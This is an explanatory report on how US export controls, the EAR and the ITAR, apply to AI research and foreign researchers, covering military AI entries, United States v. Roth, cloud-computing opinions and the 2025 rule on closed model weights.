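| Management commitment | A senior manager signs the plan and names someone to run it |
| Physical security | The chip team works behind a badge-operated door and locks up its drawings |
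| Information security | The design files sit on a separate server, and only the chip team has accounts |
| Personnel screening | The laboratory checks each person's nationality and immigration status, and whether they appear on government lists of restricted parties |
| Training | Everyone learns what they may discuss, including over lunch |
| Self-evaluation | Someone regularly compares the access records with the list of approved staff |

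The lunch matters because conversation counts as a release, so a locked server is no use if a member of the chip team explains the design to the postdoc at the whiteboard. This is the part of the plan that researchers are most likely to dislike, since they solve many problems by talking to whoever is nearby.

An AI company's models can also generate controlled information that nobody stored in a file. Just Security therefore recommends logging employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, and vetting staff according to how much they can access.

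### Which AI research needs a licence

No entry on the Commerce Control List covers machine learning as a field. A new training method, a technique for interpreting a model or a test for deceptive behaviour will usually fall into the residual class EAR99, for which an employer seldom needs a licence. Researchers also publish much of this work, and published work is outside the EAR. In January 2025 BIS added an entry for the weights of the largest closed models as part of a wider rule on AI, but that May it announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

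A company that builds AI can still hold other kinds of controlled technology. Chip design is the clearest example, and many large AI developers now design their own processors. In October 2022 the US government sharply restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, but it excluded deemed exports from some of the new requirements. American companies therefore do not need a licence under those requirements to show the related technology and source code to Chinese nationals in the United States.

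Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says* describes how the Commerce inspector general later drew attention to this exclusion. The inspector general had also checked 76 of the 17,801 applications for exports to China that BIS approved between October 2017 and September 2022, and found none that broke the regulations. So officials seem to have handled the applications properly, and the remaining risk lay in releases that didn't require one. The exclusion does not remove older controls on chip technology, so a Chinese engineer may still need a licence for a particular design.

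Cybersecurity is closer to the daily work of safety researchers. BIS controls some technology for developing "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences. The controls exclude information exchanged to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack, so a researcher who finds a flaw in a model's software can explain it to the foreign engineer who has to fix it. A team that develops new attack tools to test how well a model can use them has more reason to check the list of controlled technology. So does a team that works with encryption technology, where the exception for a company's own employees does not cover visitors from elsewhere.

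Upadhyay gave employers a much broader warning, saying that advanced AI model design, training-data frameworks with dual-use potential and certain "AI model training parameters" may need authorisation. The advice to check is reasonable, but these are areas of work, and an employer needs a licence only if an entry on the list, or a restriction on a particular recipient or purpose, covers what it wants to share. Someone who read only the warning might wrongly conclude that hiring any foreign machine-learning researcher requires a licence.

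### Whether the rule deters hiring

Judging by licences alone, the deemed-export rule affects very few people. More than 1.2 million foreign students attended American universities in 2018, according to GAO, while employers of all kinds sent BIS 969 deemed-export applications that year. The comparison is crude because most of those students did not work with controlled technology, but it suggests that the typical foreign researcher never encounters the licensing system.

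The low refusal rate is weaker evidence. *BIS Best Data Practices*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that firms rarely apply unless they expect BIS to approve. That observation is about exports to China in general, but the problem is probably worse in hiring. A company that wants to sell a machine to a Chinese customer has to apply or lose the sale, whereas a company that wants to fill a job can often choose another candidate, and no statistics count the person it passed over without an interview.

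Some evidence suggests that employers overreact. In 2023 the Justice Department sued the rocket company SpaceX, alleging that it had turned away refugees and people with asylum by wrongly claiming that export law barred it from hiring them. The department dropped the case in 2025, so no court decided whether the allegation was true. But refugees are not foreign persons under either set of regulations. If a large company with experienced lawyers can end up in a dispute over hiring them, smaller ones may well be avoiding people they could lawfully hire.

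The deemed export rule has not stopped American AI companies from recruiting abroad. Just Security cites a CSET finding that, as of July 2023, roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad. Many of them must now be citizens or permanent residents, to whom the rule does not apply, and the figure does not measure how many others would have come without the rule. Still, it makes it hard to argue that the rule has been a major barrier to AI research as a whole.

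Licensing probably burdens a small group, mainly Chinese nationals whose work brings them into contact with chips, attack tools or a sponsor's confidential technology. A wait of two or three months matters to them because a postdoctoral contract may last only two years, and a laboratory with a deadline has an obvious reason to give the work to someone who can start immediately.

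## Military AI under the arms regulations

A Chinese researcher who needs a Commerce Department licence will usually get one, if slowly, but the State Department will normally refuse the same person a licence under the ITAR, its rules for military items. The ITAR have no category for AI, but they apply to it when someone builds it into a weapon, designs it for one or helps a foreigner use it in one. Most safety research doesn't involve the ITAR, but research on military systems does, and the rules can restrict even conversations about it.

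### How a weapons list reaches software

The US Munitions List has 21 categories of "defense articles", from firearms to submarines. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), an interim rule published that January, states that an item on the list should provide "a critical military or intelligence advantage" or, if it is a firearm, have an inherently military function.

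Nearly every category also covers "technical data" directly related to its hardware, meaning information required to design, build, operate, repair, test or modify a defense article. Technical data includes software, so code that steers a listed drone comes under the same rules as the drone's blueprints. Model weights trained to pick out the drone's targets very probably do too, although the ITAR do not mention weights. Compiled programs get special treatment under the EAR but not under the ITAR.

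Many entries on the US Munitions List cover only things "specially designed" for a military item. The test for this first covers software made for use in or with a defense article, then exempts some of it, for example if documents from the time of development show that the developer built it as a general-purpose product or for both civilian and military items. A language model built for the public does not become a weapon part just because an army buys access to it, but a version that a contractor has trained further to run a listed fire control system probably does.

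Military funding can also put a project on the list. Several categories cover electronics, imaging systems and vehicles whose development the Defense Department funds, unless the contract says they are for both civil and military use. A university that accepts such funding for a sensor that recognises objects should get that wording into the contract before signing.

### Entries on autonomy and targeting

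The eCFR's *The United States Munitions List*, in its text of July 2026, has these entries among others:

| Category | What the entry covers |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | Control systems for drones "with swarming capability" |
| Aircraft | Autonomous flight controls that change a plane's course to avoid hostile threats |
| Warships and naval equipment | Control systems for unmanned vessels that navigate and avoid hazards "without human intervention" |
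| Ground vehicles | Kits for turning a listed vehicle into an unmanned one |
| Military electronics | Autonomous systems for "cooperative sensing and engagement" by underwater vehicles |
| Military electronics | High-resolution radar with "automatic target recognition", such as telling a tank from a car |
| Fire control and imaging | Fire control systems, and multispectral imaging that identifies military targets automatically |
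| Training equipment | Software for simulating battle management, military tests or the effects of weapons |

Some of these entries are broader than they look. The swarming entry covers drones that, without human input, either avoid one another, fly in formation and adapt to changes in the "operational/threat environment", or, if armed, coordinate their targeting. Because of the word "operational", the entry could arguably cover civilian swarms, such as drones that adjust to conditions while searching for earthquake survivors. The entry on unmanned vessels does not mention weapons.

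Under the January 2025 rule, ground robots that walk on legs or drive themselves also have to meet the same criteria as any other vehicle. The State Department presented this as a clarification rather than a new control.

Uncrewed, untethered underwater vessels of more than 3,000 pounds were added to the list in September 2025 if they can operate without human interaction for over 24 hours or 70 nautical miles. Commenters objected that oceanographers and oil companies use such vessels. In its final rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), published that August, the State Department accepted that some had civilian uses but kept the entry because a buyer could easily turn a large one into a weapon. It reasoned that a vessel able to operate alone for 24 hours must be able to assess and adapt to changes in its surroundings and mission.

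The State Department added an exemption for temporary exports of vessels up to 8,000 pounds for certain civilian jobs, but only if no foreigner takes ownership or control. In September 2026 it narrowed the underwater controls, effective 19 October, according to the law blog that had covered the original change in *Department of State Issues Final Rule, Effective Sept. 15, 2025, Updating ITAR* (Wise, Leonard and Schlegel, 2025).

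Another entry covers software specially designed for intelligence work that collects or analyses signals from the electromagnetic spectrum. Its present wording is temporary, and the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026) extended it to August 2028. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* (2026) describes an August 2026 rule in which Commerce eased its own controls on drones under the EAR, partly because buyers could already get similar drones elsewhere.

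### Asking which rules apply

A developer who cannot tell whether the Munitions List covers an item can ask the State Department for a ruling by sending it a "commodity jurisdiction" request.

Asking Commerce first can mislead a developer. The State Department warned in 2025 that nobody may cite a Commerce classification as evidence that an item is subject to the EAR. A company could therefore hold an official classification number for something that the State Department regards as a weapon. A ruling also applies to the item as the developer described it, so it is less useful for a model that engineers retrain every few months than for a part that rarely changes, such as a gearbox.

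### Where the ITAR are stricter

| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Most recent citizenship or permanent residency | Every citizenship ever held, plus current permanent residency |
| Fundamental research | Any organisation that is free to publish and intends to | Accredited universities and colleges in the United States |
| Advice | Mostly uncontrolled | Controlled as a "defense service" |
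| Chinese nationals | Depends on the item; BIS seldom refuses | Policy of denial |

Under the ITAR, the exemption for fundamental research covers US universities but not AI companies, British universities or the AI Security Institute in London. A US university loses the exemption if it accepts restrictions on publication, or if the US government funds the work and sets specific controls on who may see the results. Others can still rely on a separate exclusion for information in the public domain, but both provisions are narrower than their EAR counterparts. A talk at an open conference qualifies as public domain only if the conference is in the United States, and no provision lets authors send a draft containing technical data to a foreign co-author.

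Advice can count as a defense service even if the adviser uses nothing secret. An American who explains published papers on robustness to engineers working on a foreign missile may need approval. The State Department proposed revising the definition of a defense service in 2011, 2013, 2015 and 2024, but had not issued a final rule by September 2025 (Holland & Knight, 2025).

The State Department has a policy of denying licences for the countries listed in section 126.1 of the ITAR, including China. These countries also lose most exemptions. The department removed Cambodia from the list in November 2025, and said it would judge requests for Cambodia case by case and that the exemptions would become available.

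The nationality rule makes the denial policy harsher. Because the ITAR count past citizenships, the State Department may well refuse a licence for a Canadian who gave up Chinese citizenship decades ago, though a green card would remove the need for one.

### United States v. Roth

The best-known prosecution of an academic under these rules concerned early drone technology. John Reece Roth was a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee and an expert on plasma, or electrically charged gas. He owned a minority share of Atmospheric Glow Technologies, where a former student was a principal. In 2004 the Air Force hired the company to develop plasma devices for controlling small military drones in flight, and Roth worked on the project as a consultant.

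Roth had plenty of warning, according to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Roth* (2011). The contract barred foreign nationals from the project, and he signed a subcontract acknowledging that the second phase was subject to export controls. He nonetheless proposed a Chinese graduate student as one of his two assistants. After the company objected, they divided the work so that an American student would handle the controlled data at the company and the Chinese student would work at the university without it. The division did not last, and the Chinese student gained access to the project's weekly reports.

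Roth then wanted an Iranian student to take over. The university's export control officer reviewed the project, concluded that its data was controlled, and warned him not to take anything from the second phase abroad. In May 2006 Roth flew to China to lecture, carrying a printed weekly report, more reports on a flash drive, and a proposal for another weapons project on his laptop. Nobody opened the electronic files. But Roth had the Chinese student email him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's address.

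In 2008 a jury convicted him of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 counts of illegal export. He was sentenced to four years in prison (National Law Review), followed by two years of supervised release (Justice Department, *Retired University Professor Sentenced*).

On appeal, Roth argued that the data was not military, because the team planned to test the devices on a commercially available aircraft first and he had left before they went on any aircraft. The Sixth Circuit disagreed. It held that the controls applied at every stage because the project's final goal was a military drone, and that even the test stand the team had built to collect data was a defense article. It also held that the government did not have to prove Roth knew the items were on the Munitions List, only that he knew he was breaking the law. Roth took that last point to the Supreme Court without success.

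*Roth* has less bearing on ordinary campus research than its fame suggests, because the project's restrictions on staff and reports meant it was not fundamental research, and because the trial judge had told the jury to acquit anyone who honestly believed they were acting lawfully. The ruling that work from an early stage of a project can be technical data matters more for AI. Suppose a university agrees to adapt an image classifier for a military drone and spends the first year training it on ordinary photographs. Under the reasoning in *Roth*, that year's unpublished work may already be technical data, even though the team has not yet worked with a drone.

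### Exemptions for allies and their staff

Section 126.18 relaxes the nationality rule for organisations abroad. Suppose the State Department has approved a British company to receive unclassified technical data. The company can share the data with one of its engineers who also holds another citizenship, without further approval, if the engineer has a British security clearance or passes the company's own screening.

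Such screening checks for "substantive contacts", which Just Security lists as regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business ties, and other signs that someone might pass material on. Nationality alone does not disqualify anyone. This is closer to what the American review committees of the 2000s wanted for deemed exports than anything in the EAR.

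But section 126.18 helps only a foreign employer that already has approval. An American laboratory cannot use it to show technical data to a Chinese postdoc. Just Security suggests that American AI companies copy the screening method, which might help them decide whom to trust but would not replace a licence.

A newer exemption, section 126.7, covers Australia and the United Kingdom. The State Department (2024) created it in an interim rule to support AUKUS, the security partnership between those two countries and the United States. It is not limited to AUKUS projects. Hogan Lovells' *US Department of State issues final rule implementing AUKUS exemptions* explains that no licence is needed to send defense articles or provide defense services to or within the three countries, if everyone involved qualifies. An American company or university must have registered with the State Department. In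 Australia and the United Kingdom, national government bodies and approved "Authorized Users" qualify. DLA Piper (2026) puts the number of Authorized Users at more than 700.

The AI Security Institute is part of a British government department, so it can probably use this exemption. An American contractor might then be able to discuss the weaknesses of a military model with the institute's staff in London without a licence, but would still need one to discuss them with researchers in Paris or Tokyo.

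The main limit is a list of excluded technologies, which remain subject to the ordinary licensing rules. DLA Piper noted that the final rule did not shorten this list. The contractor would have to check both the list and the institute's staff. For classified items, the State Department added a provision for dual nationals of Britain or Australia and another country, who must meet further conditions.

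### Safety work on military models

Suppose a team is testing whether the targeting model in a listed radar is robust, meaning that it keeps working when conditions change or an enemy tries to fool it. The team finds a pattern of metal strips that makes the radar classify a tank as a car. Engineers would need that finding to test and modify the radar, so it is very likely technical data, and the team's Chinese postdoc cannot see it. The team's equipment may also be on the list, because one entry covers test sets specially designed for certain military electronics, including this kind of radar. If an American team member advises the French army on fixing the same fault in its own radar, that is probably a defense service.

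A general-purpose model adapted for military use is harder to classify. Tests of the original model remain under the EAR, as do tests of a version that summarises maintenance records or plans deliveries, as long as no entry on the list describes that version. If a contractor adapts the model to choose targets for a listed weapon, the adapted version and the unpublished results of testing it probably fall under the ITAR. The same people running the same test code could therefore produce results under both sets of rules. A sensible laboratory would keep the two sets of results apart and record which version of the model produced each result. Even an unadapted model can generate controlled weapons information when someone tests it for dangerous knowledge.

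The two systems differ most on publication. Under the EAR, a company can usually free a finding from control by publishing it. Under the ITAR, the State Department has held that technical data needs official authorisation before anyone puts it in the public domain. If a university group uses public images to show that classifiers in general misclassify certain patterns, it can normally publish the result as fundamental research. If the group shows which pattern defeats a particular missile's seeker, it should expect to need permission. Many papers would fall between these cases, such as one that describes a general attack and mentions that it also worked on an unnamed military system. The cautious choice is to omit the military result, but other safety researchers may need that information most.

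### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

The case for strict secrecy is that anyone who learns how a targeting model fails also learns how to make it fail. An enemy could attach metal strips to its tanks in an afternoon to fool the model. The United States would then have to retrain the model, test it again and install it on every radar in service, which could take months or years. Software companies ask researchers to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, but that works only if the researchers and everyone they tell can be trusted to wait. Arms controls are a blunt way to keep the flaw secret without relying on that trust.

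However, if outsiders cannot look for faults in a weapon, a fault may remain until an enemy finds it. The controls also exclude a large share of the people best able to look. By one count that Just Security cites, 38 per cent of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degrees in China. The ITAR do not exclude all of them, because some have since become US citizens or permanent residents. Roth argued more broadly from prison that national security depends on recruiting the best minds of any nationality. He was a poor advocate because he had ignored his own university's advice, but that does not weaken the argument.

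Secrecy is much easier to defend for a specific fault in a specific weapon, which few researchers would want to publish before it was fixed, than for methods of finding faults. An enemy gains less from knowing how to test a model than from knowing where it fails, while every developer gains from better tests. The ITAR do not control general scientific principles, but they count information required for "testing" a defense article as technical data, so they control a method tailored to a listed system in the same way as the flaw it reveals.

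Researchers can avoid some of these restrictions by testing a substitute for the military system. A university could train a similar model on public images, invite people of any nationality to attack it, and publish what they find. Americans with access to the military system could then check whether the same attacks work on it. Attacks on one image classifier often work on another, so this would reveal some faults, but it would miss any that come from the military system's own sensors or training data.

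## The search for a control on AI, and what happened to joint research, 2018 to 2024

The State Department controlled AI built into weapons, but the Commerce Department did not control most civilian AI. In 2018 Congress told the government to look for technologies that the control lists had missed, and AI was an obvious candidate. Over the next few years, BIS introduced one narrow control on software and a much broader set on chips.

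### What Congress asked for

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the EAR a lasting legal basis. The previous statute had lapsed, and presidents had kept the regulations in force under emergency powers. The new Act has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

One part of the Act, now section 4817 in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, deals with "emerging and foundational technologies". It requires the president to lead a permanent process for identifying technologies of this kind that are essential to national security and that other lists of critical technologies do not already cover. The agencies involved have to invite public comment and take account of:

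- how far foreign countries are developing the technology themselves
- what a control would do to its development in the United States
- how well a control would stop it from spreading abroad

Once the agencies have identified a technology, the Commerce Department decides how strictly to control it. At a minimum, it must require a licence for exports to any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo like the one on China. If the government had identified interpretability methods as an emerging technology, for example, the Chinese postdoc in the imaginary laboratory would probably have needed a licence to see unpublished work on them, even if nobody else did.

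Congress also barred Commerce from using section 4817 to control personal communications that transfer nothing of value or, with some exclusions, information materials such as publications. Commerce need not require licences for contributions to an industry standard. That could help engineers from several countries agree on a common way of testing models.

Commerce can write a general regulation, or it can impose an interim control by informing a particular person that they need a licence. It cited the second power when it restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

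### The 2018 request for comment

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started by asking the public for help. Its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, published in November 2018, named 14 broad categories of technology, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight. Under AI and machine learning, it listed 11 branches: neural networks, genetic algorithms, reinforcement learning, computer vision, expert systems, speech processing, natural language processing, planning, audio and video manipulation, AI cloud technologies and AI chips.

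These categories covered most of the field, including machine translation and game playing. BIS wanted to identify specific technologies within them that were important to national security and that it could control without harming American leadership. It also said that it did not seek to bring fundamental research under the EAR. New controls therefore posed little direct risk to university groups that were free to publish, but more to company safety teams that kept their methods confidential.

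The Bureau of Industry and Security (2018) allowed 30 days for comments, then extended the deadline to 10 January 2019. The US-China Business Council's *Defining “Emerging Technologies”* reports more than 230 responses.

### The objections

Many of the responses warned against broad controls. In the Council on Governmental Relations' *Comment on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2019), five associations representing universities and medical schools asked BIS to call a technology "emerging" only if it met all of several conditions. The technology would have to be required for an identifiable weapon, intelligence or terrorist application, give the United States a specific military or intelligence advantage, be unavailable abroad, and not be under development there. Hardly any AI technique would have met the last condition, because researchers in several countries were working on every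 branch of AI that BIS had listed.

The associations also objected to rules that depend on knowing about military applications the public has not heard of. Researchers cannot comply with such rules because they cannot tell when the rules apply to them.

Other groups worried about deemed exports. In *Research Stakeholders Urge Caution in Creating Export Controls for ‘Emerging Technologies’*, Schwarber (2019) reported that physics and optics societies feared losing foreign researchers in quantum technology, where few people have the necessary skills. The National Venture Capital Association said that licences for foreign staff would be a tremendous burden on start-ups. IBM supported controls on a narrow list of technologies, but complained that many categories covered things that people worldwide had used for years.

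Jason Matheny, then director of Georgetown's CSET, was more concerned with what researchers share. In *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, Matheny (2019) argued that listing all the principles, algorithms, models, weights and datasets that make up AI software was impractical. He argued that a vague rule would lead conscientious researchers to share less than the law allowed, while brazen ones would exploit the vagueness. He also pointed out that many leading AI researchers wanted to share results, code and data even where their company's work did not count as fundamental research. The exemption BIS had promised to preserve would not have protected that sharing.

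In August 2020 BIS asked for comments again, this time on "foundational" technologies. In response, Microsoft (2020) and OpenAI objected to controls based on a technology's performance, pointing out that the same facial recognition system can be used to find a missing child or a dissident. They wanted the government to restrict particular users and uses instead, and proposed building the restrictions into the technology. Software would verify each user's identity, tags would carry the restrictions over to anything derived from the original, and hardware would need authorisation before it passed on code or data.

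This might work well for a commercial product, but it seems harder to apply to safety research. A researcher looking for a way around a model's safeguards does much the same things as someone who wants to misuse the model, and software can check who is logged in more easily than it can work out what they intend.

### The control on satellite-image software

BIS did find one kind of AI software to control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) took effect that January and required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It applied to software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model often used to recognise images, to analyse geospatial imagery such as satellite pictures. The software also had to do all of the following:

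- let the user pick out objects, such as vehicles or houses, through a graphical interface, to collect examples of what to look for and what to ignore
- adjust the examples of the object to a common scale, colour and rotation
- train the network to detect the object from the examples
- use the trained network to find the object in images by matching its rotational pattern

The control did not cover a team that trained a similar network by typing commands instead of using a graphical interface. But a company whose program met the whole definition would have needed a licence to show its unpublished source code even to a British engineer in California. The only licence exception was for exports by, or consigned to, the US government.

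BIS put the software in a holding category it had created in 2012 for items that might give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. An item stays there for one year, unless BIS extends the period, while the government asks other countries to adopt the same control. For this software, the government planned to approach the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods.

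By 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was calling the geospatial imagery software an emerging technology in its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement*. The extension of the temporary control ran until 5 January 2023, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Extended for Geospatial Imagery Software*. Unless BIS extends the period again or moves an item to a permanent entry, the item becomes EAR99.

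The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, criticised the Commerce Department for asking for comments twice without putting the 2018 law into effect (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*). The department had been slow, but the law required it to consider whether a control would work, and a control on AI code that anyone could already download would have done very little.

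### Why policy turned to chips

Chips are easier to control than code because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020), a CSET paper, compared the two. Companies gave away their general-purpose AI software because they wanted as many people as possible to use it, so they had no reason to help the government keep it from foreigners. By contrast, a single firm made the most advanced machines for printing chip designs onto silicon. It produced only a few dozen a year, at about $116 million each, so they were hard to smuggle.

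Flynn and Matheny both recommended controlling the equipment that makes chips, but advised against broader controls on the chips themselves at that stage. They cited the TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. After the US government stopped Intel from supplying chips, China built it with its own processors and soon had the fastest computer in the world. Flynn thought chip controls might work if controls on the equipment came first.

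BIS's October 2022 restrictions on China covered both chips and chipmaking equipment. The chip rule applied to processors that combined high performance with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed versions with slower connections for its Chinese customers. A year later, BIS replaced the connection-speed test with tests of a chip's total performance and its performance relative to its size.

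These rules do not stop an American and a Chinese researcher from discussing a method or writing a paper together. They affect joint research indirectly, because a group in Beijing may lack the computing power to repeat an experiment its partners ran in California.

Flynn's 2020 case against controlling software also assumed that each trained AI system was good for only a single task and that existing rules already covered the dangerous ones. Large language models, however, can do many tasks with the same weights. Their developers also often keep the weights secret, so Flynn's point about software that companies want to give away does not apply. The argument still holds for open code, but it is much weaker for the weights of a closed model.

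### Three opinions on cloud computing

A researcher in another country can use an American chip or program over the internet without receiving it. BIS addressed this in three advisory opinions, which are written answers to companies' questions.

| Date | Question | BIS's answer |
|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | Does a company export anything when it provides computing power over the internet? | Not by providing the computing power alone |
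| January 2011 | Does a cloud company make a deemed export if its foreign IT staff can see controlled technology that a customer has stored? | No, because the company is not the exporter |
| November 2014 | Does a company export a program when foreign customers run it in the cloud without downloading it? | No, though it may export technology |

In the first opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) reasoned that a company that provides only computing power does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the customer. The company therefore did not have to ask about the customer's nationality. If it also sent the customer software or instructions that were not public, the EAR could apply to those. The EAR's limits on helping with missiles and chemical or biological weapons still applied, but only if the company knew its service would directly assist such work.

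BIS's second opinion was the least convincing. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that anyone who gives a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States makes a deemed export, even if they are not an exporter in the ordinary sense. BIS also did not say whether the customer might be liable for putting its data where foreign staff could see it.

The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), covers the arrangement closest to how people use AI models today. A company had asked about an online store where customers run programs on the seller's servers. BIS answered that the foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, but the program never leaves the server. No software is exported, so no export licence is needed. The same reasoning applied even to some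 encryption software that a foreign government would otherwise have needed a licence to obtain.

On this reasoning, the American laboratory in the earlier example does not export its model when the London colleague sends prompts to the model. Therefore, before June 2026, remote access was the easiest way for foreign researchers to test a closed American model.

The comparison is imperfect because BIS based each opinion on the facts in the company's request and warned that different facts could lead to a different answer. The cloud company in 2009 could not see what its customers were running, whereas an AI developer can often read prompts and answers, so it is more likely to know if someone is using its model to work on a weapon. The opinions also do not cover the ITAR. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that BIS was the only main export agency to have issued formal guidance on cloud computing.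 Even so, Mayer Brown found in 2026 that companies relied widely on all three opinions, which were still on the BIS website.

### How much American AI research depends on foreigners

Matheny warned that controls on AI software would make the United States less attractive to foreign researchers, and noted that more than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers were immigrants. CSET later put the figure for leading AI researchers at about 70 per cent, though its count also included people educated abroad.

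The share of researchers at leading AI conferences who took their first degrees in China rose from 29 per cent in 2019 to 38 per cent in 2024, according to figures from the think tank MacroPolo cited by Just Security. The figures cover researchers from all over the world, so the increase partly reflects the growth of AI research in China itself.

Just Security also cites a MacroPolo figure that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. That seems too high for the whole group, given how many papers at these conferences come from Chinese universities and companies. It may cover only elite researchers. None of these figures is specific to safety researchers.

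### Whether scientists worked together less

Two studies measured how science changed as relations between the United States and China worsened. In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) used CVs and publication records to compare how ethnically Chinese scientists and others fared over time. (This is not the Flynn who wrote about chips.) Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4 per cent less likely to stay in the country afterwards. More of them went to other English-speaking countries instead.

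Scientists in China also began to cite American work much less, although Americans cited Chinese work as much as before. Ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States became 2 to 6 per cent less productive, which the study linked to growing anti-Chinese sentiment.

New export controls on AI cannot explain the change in where students went, because BIS did not introduce the satellite-image control until 2020 or the chip rules until 2022. The older deemed-export rule was in force throughout but had not become stricter. The threat of new controls may have deterred some people, though the study could not separate that effect from those of visa problems, criminal investigations or a feeling of being unwelcome.

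Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) looked at a more specific cause in *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began investigating scientists it suspected of hiding foreign funding or appointments. The study compared two groups of American life scientists: those who had previously worked with colleagues in China, and those whose foreign collaborators were elsewhere. After the investigations began, the first group became less productive than the second.

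This is better evidence of a chilling effect, because both groups had worked with foreigners and differed mainly in which country those foreigners came from. But the NIH was enforcing disclosure rules, and an export licence would not have protected anyone from its investigations. Other things also changed in these years. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to the prosecution of several academics. In 2020 President Trump barred some Chinese graduate students with suspected military links from entering the country, and the pandemic stopped most travel.

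The Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive some or all items subject to the EAR, would allow a more direct test of export rules. It includes several Chinese universities. A study could compare how often Americans wrote papers with colleagues at a university before and after BIS listed it, using similar unlisted universities as a comparison.

Adding a university to the Entity List can have direct practical effects. In 2020 the Harbin Institute of Technology lost access to MATLAB, a program that engineers use for calculations, after BIS added the university to the list. But the EAR does not cover published research, so an American can still write an open paper with someone at a listed university. If such papers became rarer, much of the decline might come from caution rather than from anything the rules forbid.

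Neither of the two studies looks at AI safety research separately, so it is hard to know how far their findings apply to it. AI researchers publish much of their work online, often with the code, so they can learn from one another without formal collaboration. But a safety researcher who wants to discuss an unpublished way around a model's safeguards has more reason than most biologists to be nervous about a foreign colleague. Such conversations rarely leave a trace in publication records, so a study of co-authorship would mostly fail to detect a decline in them.

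## The control on closed model weights, January 2025 to November 2026

Until 2025, the only AI software the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had singled out for control was a type of program for analysing satellite images. In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added the weights of the largest closed-weight models to the Commerce Control List under a new entry, ECCN 4E091. A closed-weight model is one whose developer has not published its weights. Most of the rule dealt with how many advanced chips each country could buy.

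The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. BIS abandoned it two days before that deadline and never enforced it. The text is still worth reading closely because it shows how the US government would have licensed general-purpose AI models and because summaries of it disagree.

### Counting operations

The entry covered the "parameters", or weights, of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more "operations". Operations are the individual calculations, such as additions and multiplications, that a computer performs during training. The count included fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, but not collecting and selecting the data.

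BIS illustrated the count with a single layer of a neural network that has N weights. For each piece of training data:

1. The computer runs the data forward through the layer. It multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2N operations.
2. It then works backwards from the error to find out how to adjust each weight. This takes twice as many, 4N.
3. The total is 6N operations. With D pieces of data, training takes 6 × N × D.

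For a language model, a piece of data is a token, which is roughly three-quarters of an English word. Training a model with a trillion parameters (10¹²) on 17 trillion tokens (1.7 × 10¹³) takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and for those models N counts only the active weights.

BIS also anticipated that a developer might train a small model on the output of a large one. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from one other model, the developer also had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished too, the developer had to include the operations used to train it.

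This could have applied to some safety tools. Suppose a company trained a small filter to block dangerous requests, mostly on examples written by its closed model. Training the filter might have taken only 10²² operations. But if the closed model took 2 × 10²⁶, on a literal reading the filter counted as a model of that size, and its weights came under the same control. The company could have avoided this by publishing the examples, though that might have helped people get around the filter.

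### Which models escaped

Published weights stayed outside the EAR, however large the model.

Anyone who trained a published model further and kept the result private was exempt too, up to a limit. The extra training could take 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the training operations, whichever was higher. (The regulation does not make clear whose training operations, but the original model's is the natural reading.) In its introduction to the rule, BIS gave the fixed figure as 2 × 10²⁵, which does not match the regulation. Here are some imaginary cases, using the regulation's figure:

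| Operations to train the published model | Extra private training | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 7 × 10²⁵ | Free, because the total is under 10²⁶ |
| 9 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Free, because the extra training is within the limit |
| 9 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Controlled, unless a stronger published model exists |
| 4 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 × 10²⁶ | Free, because a quarter of the original is 10²⁶ |

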